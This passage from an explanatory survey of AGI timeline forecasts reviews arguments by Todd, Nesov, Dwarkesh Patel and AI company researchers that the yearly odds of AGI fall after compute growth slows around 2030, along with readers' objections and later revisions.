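Todd describes the next few years as a race in which AI's revenue and its ability to do research must grow fast enough to overcome shortages of compute and researchers before those shortages slow progress. He expects the race to be decided between 2028 and 2032, and cites Epoch AI's model of lead times as support for a slowdown in that period.

Frontier AI revenue tripled in 2024, grew 4.7x in 2025 and was growing at 5.5x a year by September 2026. It will reach $10 trillion a year in a little over four years if it keeps tripling annually, or in 2.7 years at the latest rate. Todd guesses that AI that brought in that much revenue would be close to AGI, since white-collar workers worldwide earn about $25 trillion a year.

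The supply of chips makes the faster path difficult. According to Dylan Patel, the most Anthropic has earned is $50 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, earning $10 trillion a year would take 200 GW. Patel expects the whole world to have slightly more than that at the end of 2028, but companies will use much of it to train models instead of serving customers. The faster path would therefore require AI to earn considerably more per chip than it does now.

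Todd then gives three scenarios, assuming no major pause in AI development:

- **Fast, 40%.** AI has transformative effects within the next few years, before growth slows.
- **Medium, 30%.** AI hasn't reached that point by 2029 and progress slows, but it is close enough to get there before 2036. AI that can replace programmers probably arrives in the early 2030s. AGI follows about a year later, or after a slower transition of three to ten years.
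- **Long and other outcomes, 30%.** AI becomes excellent at clearly defined tasks but can't do the open-ended work that would speed up the economy or science. Apart from a lot of automation, the world looks fairly normal for decades.

The medium scenario greatly weakens the claim that AGI will come much later if it doesn't come by about 2030. If the fast scenario runs until the end of 2029 and the medium one from 2030 to 2035, a 40% chance over the first three and a quarter years is about 15% a year. Half of the remaining 60% falls in the next six years, which is about 11% a year, only about a quarter lower. If the fast scenario instead runs until the end of 2030, the yearly probability rises slightly, from 11% to 13%. In both cases, the yearly probability doesn't drop sharply until after 2035.

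This doesn't fit well with Todd's statement that the yearly probability "decreases substantially" if AI can't contribute to AI research before 2028–2032. But his scenarios are rough, and he says his figures can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. If he moved 15 points from the medium scenario to the long one, the yearly probability for 2030 to 2035 would fall by about two thirds, to under 5%. The scenarios also give dates for transformative AI, and AGI might arrive several years later.

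As in Shulman's version, the wait depends on how close AI is to AGI when progress slows. If at the end of 2029 AI is still two years from AGI at today's pace, Todd's estimate of the slowdown puts AGI between the end of 2034 and the end of 2036. If it is six years away, his estimate puts AGI between the end of 2044 and the end of 2050.

### Objections from readers

When Todd posted the first version on the Effective Altruism Forum, several readers objected to its use of predictions by the heads of AI companies, who benefit from exaggeration. Todd replied that he quoted the predictions only to introduce the question and that his argument didn't depend on them.

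Others cited surveys with much later dates. In one, AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all jobs by 2116. In another, forecasters with strong track records gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081. Todd answered that the forecasters had made their estimates in 2022, before ChatGPT, and had badly misjudged the growth of compute. The AI experts had also given a 25% chance that AI would do every task better than humans by 2032, which is hard to reconcile with their 2116 estimate.

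A third objection was that the AI companies' own revenue projections seemed far too low if they were about to build AGI. OpenAI was projecting $100 billion to $120 billion for 2029, and Anthropic $34.5 billion for 2027. Todd replied that revenue would lag behind the AI's abilities, but he conceded that OpenAI's figure was hard to explain. The objection has since lost its force, because by October 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than twice its forecast for 2027.

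The most technical criticism came from a reader on another forum, who calculated that training a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute in 2028 would require a system costing about $360 billion, not the tens of billions Todd had suggested. Todd had counted effective compute, expecting a run with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute on a system costing about $60 billion, and a further factor of about 300 from better algorithms. The reader answered that many algorithmic improvements help only at a certain scale or for particular abilities. Those that hold across many orders of magnitude add perhaps 1.5x a year, by the reader's estimate, which would give a factor of about eight over the same period.

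Todd accepted that this was beyond his expertise. If the reader is right, AI will progress much less during the fast period than Todd expects, and AGI by 2030 is less likely. A slowdown in compute would also hold back progress more, because less of that progress would come from algorithms.

### Todd's own case against AGI by 2030

Todd thinks the strongest argument against his view is that AI may stay poor at work that is hard to check. AI companies now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and coding. But much professional work can take months, depend on knowledge of the people involved, and have no clear measure of success. If AI stays poor at such work, AI companies will automate the tasks that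 are easy to check and then have little more to sell. Revenue will stop growing, cheaper open models will catch up, and investors will stop paying for larger training systems.

In 2025, Todd's main example of work that AI might not master was original research. He dropped it from the revision because AI has now solved many open problems in mathematics. His remaining argument is narrower and concerns long, poorly defined projects.

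Todd replies that AI is improving at those too. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection, although AI started from a lower level. Small gains in reliability can also make a large difference. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Reliability is still a weakness. In September 2026 the best models could do tasks of over 16 hours half of the time, but they reached 80% success only on tasks of about three hours.

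In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The coming slowdown makes that gap more important. A two-year lag between coding and messy work at today's pace becomes a delay of five to seven years if those two years of progress fall after the slowdown.

War or regulation could also delay AGI into the late 2030s. In February 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories, though Todd thought an emergency US effort could restore the chip supply within a couple of years. Unlike a shortage of lithography machines, such a delay could interrupt the scale-up before AI had used up its one-time gains. The yearly probability of AGI would then fall during the interruption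 and rise again once growth resumed.

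## Vladimir Nesov, 2025: what happens to compute when spending stops rising

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the discussion forum LessWrong, published *Slowdown After 2028* in May 2025. It has the most explicit arithmetic of any version of the argument. Nesov estimates what recent training systems cost and extends the trend until nobody could pay for the next one. He concludes that if growth then came only from cheaper computing, repeating the growth of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

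### The calculation

| System | Chips | Cost | FLOP per second | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 24,000 A100s | not estimated | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 (OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas) | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | $22–28 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028, if the trend continues | not estimated | $140 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁸ |

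Between 2022 and 2026 the speed of the largest system rises about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year. Its cost rises 2.35x a year between 2024 and 2026. At that pace a 2028 system costs $140 billion, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and a 2030 system costs $770 billion. He doesn't think anyone could fund the 2030 system unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. This puts his limit on funding somewhat below Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster.

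Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper. A 2024 system cost about $45,000 per chip, including everything around the chip. A Blackwell system costs about $55,000 per chip, and each chip does 2.5 times as much work. The price of a given amount of computing therefore halved in two years, which means the computing a dollar buys grew 1.42x a year. Nesov rounds this to 1.4x, in line with Epoch AI's estimate at the time.

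From 2022 to 2028 compute grows about 2,000-fold. At 1.4x a year, the next such increase takes 22 to 23 years, which gives the date of 2050. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth is 3.7 times slower. The date is fairly sensitive to the growth rate. At 1.49x a year, the rate Epoch AI's dashboard now shows for AI chips, the increase would take 19 years.

The calculation counts only compute. If better algorithms kept adding 3x a year, growth in effective compute would fall from about 11x a year to 4x, a slowdown of roughly 40% instead of 73%, measured in orders of magnitude. Nesov doubts that algorithmic gains compound in this way, because many improvements help only the models of their day. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, his running collection of notes, he compares them to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears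 the year after, but doesn't end up with 1,000 times as much fruit.

Nesov put the lasting gains in transformer design at about 5x over six years, or 1.3x a year. With that figure, growth slows by about 60%. Someone replied that most recognised improvements, including the transformer itself, have kept working at larger scales.

### The replies about growth after 2028

One reader of the post built a forecast from the supply of chips instead of the supply of money. The reader estimated that chips currently improve 1.35x a year, production of AI chips grows 1.65x, and the share of them used in a single training run grows 1.5x. These multiply to about 3.3x a year, close to Nesov's rate. In this forecast, after the one-time gains run out, the share stops growing, production grows 1.3x and chips improve 1.2x, which gives 1.56x a year. Todd later got the same product with 1.2x for production and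 1.3x for chips. At 1.56x a year, the second 2,000-fold increase takes 17 years and ends in about 2045.

Nesov at first defended the slower rate. He calculated that chip designers' profits make up at most 60% of the cost of a system, so even if competition removed them entirely, the date would move by less than three years. If prices fell before 2029, the difference between the two periods would be larger, because more of the growth would happen in the fast one.

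Nesov then found a reason to expect spending to keep rising slowly. The largest investment projects of the internet boom around 2000 cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. Similar growth after an AI boom would allow a training system of about $840 billion by 2050. This would increase compute by about 1.1x a year, on top of the 1.4x from cheaper computing, and he accepted 2045 as the more likely date.

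However, he expected the growth to be uneven, with "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s as AI companies failed, followed by faster growth from a lower level. If so, the yearly probability of AGI would be lowest just after the crash and then partly recover.

Another reader asked why chips should keep improving, since better chips take ever more research and the research budgets of the companies that design them will level off if spending on chips does. Nesov answered that the price of computing had fallen for decades even though people could rarely say in advance what would sustain the trend, so he took its continuation as a starting point. He agreed that if the trend failed, the slowdown would be worse than the one described in his post.

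### The delay before progress slows

A commenter who otherwise agreed with the post expected that if growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. Developers need time to learn how to use a much larger system, and researchers can keep finding better algorithms with the chips they already have. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies froze both their compute and their hiring, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

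Nesov later described the same delay in terms of breakthroughs. He wrote that more compute makes some breakthroughs possible, and that researchers find the easy ones quickly but may take several years to find those that need a new concept. The chance of AGI in a given year therefore depends on how fast compute grew over the previous few years.

This makes 2030 a poor year to test the argument. If the last big increase comes in 2028 or 2029, its benefits will still be arriving in 2031, so rapid progress that year wouldn't show that the slowdown hasn't happened. The longer lead times that Epoch AI describes have the opposite effect, because they slow the growth of compute before spending reaches its limit.

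### Running out of text

Nesov had two reasons to think that a second 2,000-fold increase would achieve less than the first. One was a shortage of text. Epoch AI had estimated how much text exists, and Nesov added that newer models need more of it than older rules of thumb suggest.

Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which consist of many parts and pass each token through only a few of them. Such a model can match an ordinary one with three to six times less compute, but it needs just as much text, and a developer who spends the saved compute on a larger model needs more text. Nesov estimated that a model using one thirty-second of its parts at a time learns best from about 240 tokens per active parameter (an adjustable setting that takes part in processing a token), compared with about 40 for an ordinary model.

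By that rule, the 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run he expected in 2026 would use 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, and the developers of two models released in spring 2025 reported using 36 trillion and 40 trillion. Repeating text about five times works almost as well as using new text, so 40 trillion tokens can substitute for 200 trillion. The 2028 run would need 1,400 trillion. A developer might reach that by repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but the model would learn little from the later repetitions.

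The result depends on how much usable text there is. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, and three passes through that would be enough for the 2028 model, though much of the text is low-quality. One reader worried that even varied text may be repetitive in substance, because ten thousand descriptions of churches mostly teach a model the same thing about describing churches. Nesov replied that the measured returns to more data already include this effect.

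Nesov has since softened the premise. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), he assumes 200 trillion distinct tokens, perhaps half of them text, and finds this enough for the largest models of 2026 if they use an eighth of their parameters at a time. The 2028 model would need 4.5 times as much data, and the 2031 model 15 times as much. Developers can compensate by making the 2031 model about four times larger than would otherwise be best and training it on the same data about four times. Some measurements from May 2026 support this remedy, but they come from models trained with about 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 20 billion times less than the 2031 model. If the remedy works at the 2031 model's scale, scarce data makes progress more expensive but doesn't stop it.

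### Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities

The other reason was that reinforcement learning on checkable answers might only draw out abilities a model already has. By early 2025 this training had produced models that reason at length before answering, and many people expected it to drive progress even if other kinds of scaling slowed. Nesov saw no public evidence that the gains continued beyond a modest amount of training, or that they extended much beyond competition mathematics and coding.

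He relied mainly on an experiment by Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Further training moved this crossover to a lower number of attempts. This suggested that the training made models more reliable at solutions they could already find by luck, and that the base model's success rate at the crossover might be a permanent ceiling.

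One reader argued that even if that were true, repeating the process could bring further gains. Suppose a base model solves 30% of problems in one attempt and 70% within 100 attempts, and reinforcement learning raises its one-attempt rate to 70%. Developers could use its correct solutions to train a new base model that starts at 70% and solves still more within 100 attempts, then repeat the process. The method needs answers that a computer can check, and nobody knew whether the gains would level off.

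Nesov wrote in May 2025 that this uncertainty should mostly resolve by 2028. For mathematics it resolved much sooner. By early 2026 he had concluded, contrary to his earlier premise, that reinforcement learning does more than draw out existing abilities. Even models the size of DeepSeek-V3, which is small by current standards, had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and language models had begun to solve open technical problems. None of these results comes from repeating Yue and colleagues' comparison, so larger base models may explain part of the improvement, but it is hard to believe that a base model would solve open problems by luck in a few hundred attempts.

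The doubt about generality remains. As Nesov now describes it, this kind of training produces deep skill only in the tasks that developers select, which leaves models brilliant at some things and weak at others. He estimates that compute is no longer what limits the number of tasks:

1. One gigawatt of computing costs about $12 billion a year, so three months cost $3 billion.
2. At $10 per million tokens, that pays for 300 trillion tokens of output.
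3. A task takes about 300,000 tokens, if the model makes 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens each.
4. The budget therefore covers about a billion tasks.

People can't write a billion different tasks and ways to grade them. If AI could, it would be able to find its own weaknesses and train itself to fix them. After OpenAI released its Astra model in 2026, Nesov thought the first prototypes of an AI that does this were plausible in 2027, about a year earlier than he had expected. Grading remains the difficult part for the long, poorly defined projects that worry Todd.

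### From a limit on money to a limit on chips

Nesov's 2028 system would need about 5 GW of power and $60 billion for buildings and electricity, in addition to the $140 billion for hardware. He soon noticed that companies weren't announcing enough sites of that size. In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, he thought that 2 GW was more likely for 2028 and that 5 GW sites would appear between 2029 and 2031. On that schedule, compute growth would start to slow in about 2026, and compute would level off a few years later than in the post.

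A change in chip design has since made up most of the difference. Nvidia's Rubin chips do far more calculations per second than their predecessors when they use 8-bit numbers, and Nesov took this as a sign that companies can now train even their largest models with 8-bit numbers. A gigawatt of Rubin chips performs about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. The largest site that Epoch AI projects for 2028 has 2.26 GW. Filled with Rubin chips, it would reach about 85% of the speed in Nesov's 2028 row with less than half the power. But his row counted 16-bit calculations, and the switch to 8 bits is a one-time gain.

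More money has also become available than Nesov assumed. When a reader asked what revenue would justify these systems, he said that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns about $100 billion a year. He thought this could sustain a $200 billion project every two years. According to 80,000 Hours, frontier AI companies together reached about $100 billion in revenue in 2026, so the 2028 system now looks affordable.

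Investment is growing faster than revenue. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, report that Elon Musk's SpaceX aims to add at least 6 to 8 GW in 2027, at a cost of $300 billion to $500 billion. They judge the plan realistic, although SpaceX earns much less than its rivals. That one year of spending could build two of Nesov's 2028 systems, including the buildings. It makes his $770 billion system harder to dismiss by 2030, though it wouldn't pay for one.

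His more recent forecasts therefore start from the supply of chips. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* estimates how much compute a leading company will have and how much of it will go to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general knowledge from large amounts of data.

| Year of model | Power used for pretraining | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ |
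| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

Compute grows about 4x a year until 2029 and about 1.7x a year for the next two years. Models generally come out about a year after the system that trained them is ready, so the fast period ends with the systems of 2028, as in the original post. But the slower rate is closer to the commenter's 1.56x than to Nesov's 1.4x. Nesov expects the 2031 model to improve on the 2028 model by about two thirds as much as the 2028 model improves on the 2026 model. The later gain takes three years instead of two, so the yearly pace of improvement falls by a little over half.

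These figures may be too low for the later years. Nesov used a forecast from SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's firm, that the world would add about 45 GW of AI computing each year from 2027 to 2030. By August 2026, Patel expected annual additions to roughly double between 2027 and 2029. If leading companies get the same share of a larger total, the slowdown after 2029 would be milder.

In a later note, Nesov describes the slowdown as a lengthening of the time between tenfold increases in model size, from one year to two and then four. Companies could run models with about 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and he expects 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each increase may bring a similar improvement in ability. He now expects the big slowdown in compute from 2032 onward.

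*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a LessWrong post from summer 2026, examines what happens if AI starts to automate its own development (recursive self-improvement, or RSI) just before the slowdown. In its scenario, AI takes over the routine work of building new models between 2028 and 2032. These models learn new skills only when someone trains the next version, so they need far more compute before they can speed up research dramatically. Because lithography machines are scarce, a thousandfold increase in compute has to wait for robots to build new industry, which takes another decade even if the robot industry doubles every year. Here the exception to the two-part claim occurs on the research side, but physical limits still hold progress back for years.

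### Nesov's own odds

Nesov's post gives no probability of AGI. He meant its long gap between 2028 and 2050 to apply only if reinforcement learning failed to scale and nobody made any other major advance, which he did not particularly expect. The gap is easy to read as a prediction that AGI will come either very soon or in the middle of the century, but his forecast at about the same time was less stark than that.

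In mid-2025 Nesov gave a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and 30% by about 2030. He put another 50% on 2030 to 2045 and the remaining 20% on later years, partly because governments might agree on a lasting pause. His median was about 2034.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in the period | Average per calendar year | Yearly probability if it has not arrived before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028–2030 | 20% | 6.7 points | 8% |
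| 2031–2045 | 50% | 3.3 points | 8% |

Nesov expected two more orders of magnitude of compute by about 2030 and three more by 2045, so his odds amount to about 15 percentage points for each order of magnitude, almost the even spread that Shulman used. Because compute grows half as fast after 2030, the chance he gave in 2025 of AGI arriving in any particular calendar year also halves. But the yearly chance, given that AGI hasn't already arrived, doesn't fall, because each order of magnitude ruled out by 2030 makes the next more likely to suffice, which cancels the effect of slower growth. On these figures, someone who reached 2031 without AGI would have no reason to think it less likely in the following year than it had been in 2029.

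By early 2026 he had moved somewhat closer to the two-part claim. He gave AGI about a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 or 2027 and about 10% a year from then until 2032, with a median of 2032 or 2033. If each 10% applies only when AGI has not yet arrived, the total is 34% by the end of 2030 and 47% by the end of 2032. He expected notably lower odds from 2032 to 2038 and lower ones still after that, but gave no figures for either period. Most of his probability depended on breakthroughs that nobody had yet made and that more compute would make possible. He also thought that a world still without AGI between 2035 and 2045 would be more likely to ban it as attitudes changed, which would lower the odds further.

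## Dwarkesh Patel and AI company researchers: the argument in interviews

Dwarkesh Patel made the whole argument in one paragraph at the end of his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. The essay appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast website on 2 June 2025, a few weeks after Nesov's post.

Patel calls AGI timelines "very lognormal". A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Its values cluster at the low end and trail off slowly towards the high end, as incomes roughly do. If the wait for AGI is lognormal, the most likely date is early, but AGI could also come much later.

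Patel argues that training compute, which has driven AI's progress, can't keep growing more than 4x a year past 2030, because chips, power and the share of economic output that can go to training are limited. Progress must then come mainly from better algorithms, but researchers will already have found the easy improvements, at least within deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and underlies today's AI. He concludes that the yearly probability of AGI then "craters".

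Shulman made the same argument to Patel in 2023, but he also estimated how much compute AGI might need. Patel gives no such estimate, and no figures for the limits. In the Limitless Podcast episode *Dwarkesh Patel* the following month, he said that energy, advanced chip capacity and the available share of economic output would run out by 2028, or 2030 at the latest. "Run out" is too strong, because Epoch AI and Nesov estimate that the supply of compute will keep growing after 2030, but more slowly.

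### How far the odds fall

A lognormal curve on its own gives a much gentler decline than Patel describes. For example, a forecaster in June 2025 might use a lognormal curve with a median wait of seven years and a two-thirds chance that AGI arrives between early 2028 and mid-2044. The most likely date is then around the start of 2028. The chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, peaks at about 11% in 2029, but is still 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. This chance falls because a long wait is weak evidence that AGI is hard to build. The curve has no sudden drop in 2030, so such a drop has to come from the limits on compute.

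The yearly probability implied by Patel's own odds does seem to drop more sharply. In the essay he gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn on the job as well as a person, for any white-collar work. According to the Limitless Podcast summary of his interview, he gives AGI a 60% chance by 2040. If both figures describe the same event, the yearly probability is about 9% through 2032 and 3% from then until 2040. But if by AGI he means something harder than learning on the job, his odds of AGI by 2032 are below 50% and the drop is smaller.

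### Why Patel doubted that AGI was near

Patel spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, such as ones that tidy transcripts or pick out clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and they didn't improve with practice. A human editor gradually learns what Patel and his audience like, but a model loses what it learned when the session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

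For this reason Patel thought that if AI stopped improving in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, and do them as well as a good manager could in a week. He put AI's learning on the job at 2032, since it needed a method nobody had yet found.

Patel defended 2032, then seven years away, by pointing out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years before. The slowdown he predicts would barely weaken that comparison. Training compute that grows 4x a year increases by 4.2 orders of magnitude in seven years. If it grows 4x a year for five years and then 1.5x a year for two, it increases by 3.4 orders of magnitude, about four fifths as many. Even odds by 2032 are therefore compatible with a sharp fall in the yearly odds afterwards.

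Whether slower compute growth would lower the odds of finding a way for AI to learn on the job is less clear, but one of Patel's own examples suggests it might. The training method behind reasoning models looked simple once the Chinese company DeepSeek had published its version, yet by his count OpenAI took two years after GPT-4 to release its first such model. If even simple ideas need that much engineering and experiment, discoveries would slow when compute growth does, as Todd argues.

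### The replies from Kokotajlo and Greenblatt

Daniel Kokotajlo, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, replied under the essay that he and Patel disagreed less than it seemed. His median estimate for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was 2028. He thought AI would outperform the best programmers early that year, which he considered roughly comparable to Patel's tax milestone.

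They disagreed mainly about when AI would learn on the job, which Kokotajlo expected by the end of 2028 rather than 2032. He reasoned that algorithmic progress would speed up once AI could outperform the best programmers, and again once AI did all the research. Advances that seemed years away would then arrive within months. Until a better method appeared, companies could retrain their models every week, and later every day, on data from their work. If Kokotajlo is right, AI will start to speed up its own development before growth in compute slows. In his reply, he didn't dispute that the odds would fall if this didn't happen.

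Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, like Patel, expected AI to transform the world in roughly 2032. But he disagreed with Patel's claim that reinforcement learning is nothing like the way people learn. Greenblatt thought people learn mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which an AI could also do. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking.

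One of his calculations counts against the second part of the claim, that the odds fall after 2030. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computing in a lifetime, and he expected training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP soon, over 3,000 times as much. If an AI learned as efficiently as a person, existing computers would already be enough to make it far more capable than any human. AGI might then depend on finding a better learning method, and a slowdown in compute growth would delay it only by slowing that search.

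Greenblatt thought AI would probably use far more data and compute to automate AI research before it could learn from little experience as well as the best people do. That route depends on compute continuing to grow.

### Patel's later forecasts

By December 2025 Patel's forecast had moved later. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AGI "in the next decade or two", defining it as AI that can fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He thought AI companies would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 but still wouldn't have AGI. This forecast fits badly with "this decade or bust", because it makes AGI likely in years for which he had predicted low odds in his June essay.

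The December essay gives some support for a slowdown. Patel cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs about a million times more compute to match the gain from one new generation of GPT. If compute grows 4x a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years, and at 1.5x it takes 34. Companies could make part of that increase quickly because they had so far used little compute for this kind of training, but they could do so only once.

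Patel also rejected the idea that AIs doing research would find the missing method. He found it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

Eleven months later he reversed that judgement. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier that year he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

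Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. OpenAI's agents had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, although AI had shown little ability to come up with deep new questions. Mathematicians care about such questions because they want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can measure. Patel therefore thinks persistence and wide reading will take AI further in AI research than in mathematics. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

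In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel predicts that AI could progress as much in a single year as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-6. He concedes that GPT-6 still can't replace his video editor, so his 2025 complaint still holds. But he no longer thinks AI has to overcome this weakness before it can do AI research.

The most substantial objection Patel answers came from Cindy Wu, who wrote that AI research is only as checkable as its measure of success. Someone has to turn a vague goal into a number that a system can't game, which she considers most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The first is objective and easy to compute, and developers have relied on it for years. But they can't learn much from either measure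 about how AI will handle the long, poorly defined projects that Todd expects to be hardest for it.

Wu also doubted that AI could produce the data needed for training. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, had compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers do without help from experts in other fields. If AI can do the rest of those researchers' work, it can probably do this work too.

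Patel's new forecast makes AGI by 2030 more likely than his old one did. In 2025 he based his forecast on the growth of compute, and now he bases it on AI doing the research. If AI is doing the research before compute growth slows, the slowdown will matter much less. Otherwise, his earlier reasons for expecting lower odds still apply, because success in mathematics doesn't increase the supply of chips or power.

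Many people shortened their timelines that month, after METR reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should shorten but complained that the report mostly confirmed what the companies had already said. He put the chance that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were now shortening their timelines too much.

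Erdil's forecast also changed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel's summary of a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, whereas in 2025 his median for automating remote work alone was about 2045.

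By these figures, if an intelligence explosion led quickly to full automation, Erdil's odds would be about 10% a year until 2029 and 4% a year from then until 2040. In 2025 his yearly odds were nearly flat. He still rejects the idea that AGI is likely by 2030, but his odds now fall over time much as the two-part claim describes.

### Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken

Patel had discussed the argument with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025. He presented it as the view of Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had been on the show earlier. They didn't expect AGI before the fast growth in compute ended around 2030, so they thought the yearly chance of AGI would fall after that.

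Douglas agreed about the shape and called it "a bimodal distribution", one with two peaks. He said that the "this decade or bust" section of *Situational Awareness* came out of a conversation he had with Aschenbrenner. He stressed that companies could still increase training compute dramatically over the next couple of years, especially for reinforcement learning. Of the company researchers and executives discussed here, he comes closest to stating both parts of the claim. However, two peaks aren't quite what Patel or Aschenbrenner describes. A second peak would mean that the odds rise again later, and Douglas didn't say why they would.

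Patel then asked whether they would be living in the "bust" world if AI still couldn't use a computer reasonably reliably by mid-2026. Douglas said he would be extremely surprised and would expect AGI later, but he wouldn't necessarily conclude that it was a bust. He allowed that companies might have concentrated on programming instead. His answer is reasonable because the argument is about what happens when compute growth slows, and one disappointing year before then would be weak evidence either way.

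They also estimated how many human-level AIs the world's chips could run. Patel cited a figure of 100 million H100-equivalents by 2028 from *AI 2027*. If one H100 does about as many calculations a second as a brain, that is enough for 100 million AI workers. Douglas instead used tokens, guessing that an H100 could produce about 1,000 a second from a medium-sized model. Patel recalled a paper that put human thought at about 10 tokens a second. At those rates, each chip would match 100 people, so 100 million chips could do the thinking of 10 billion people.

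The difference matters for the exception, in which AI's earnings or inventions overcome the slowdown, because ten billion AI workers could do far more than 100 million to design chips and plan power stations. Even so, Douglas thought a severe shortage of compute for running AI was highly likely in 2027 and 2028, followed by a delay while chipmakers caught up.

Douglas also argued that AI could speed up research without having good ideas of its own. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, says that about 5% of his ideas work. An AI that only carried out such a researcher's ideas, but 100 times faster, would still make a large difference. Patel pointed out that Shazeer probably doesn't have enough compute to test all his ideas. If so, faster coding wouldn't prevent algorithmic progress from slowing along with growth in compute.

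Patel's June essay quotes Bricken as saying that even if AI progress stalled completely, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. This contradicts the second part of the argument as applied to office work, but not as applied to AGI, because the models he describes might lack general intelligence.

He also attributed the point to Douglas, and the two views are compatible. A stall in 2030 could make AGI less likely in each later year while companies kept automating jobs with the models they had. The revenue could then pay for more chips and end the stall. By Patel's own estimate, existing models would eliminate fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs, which makes that recovery less likely.

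### What the heads of AI companies predict

The heads of the largest AI companies have made well-known predictions that AGI will come soon, but those predictions don't include the claim that it will otherwise come much later. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he gave no reason why the odds of its arrival would fall if it didn't come soon.

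Todd's 2025 article opened with three statements from that January. Sam Altman wrote in his blog post *Reflections* that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Amodei expected very powerful AI within two or three years. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

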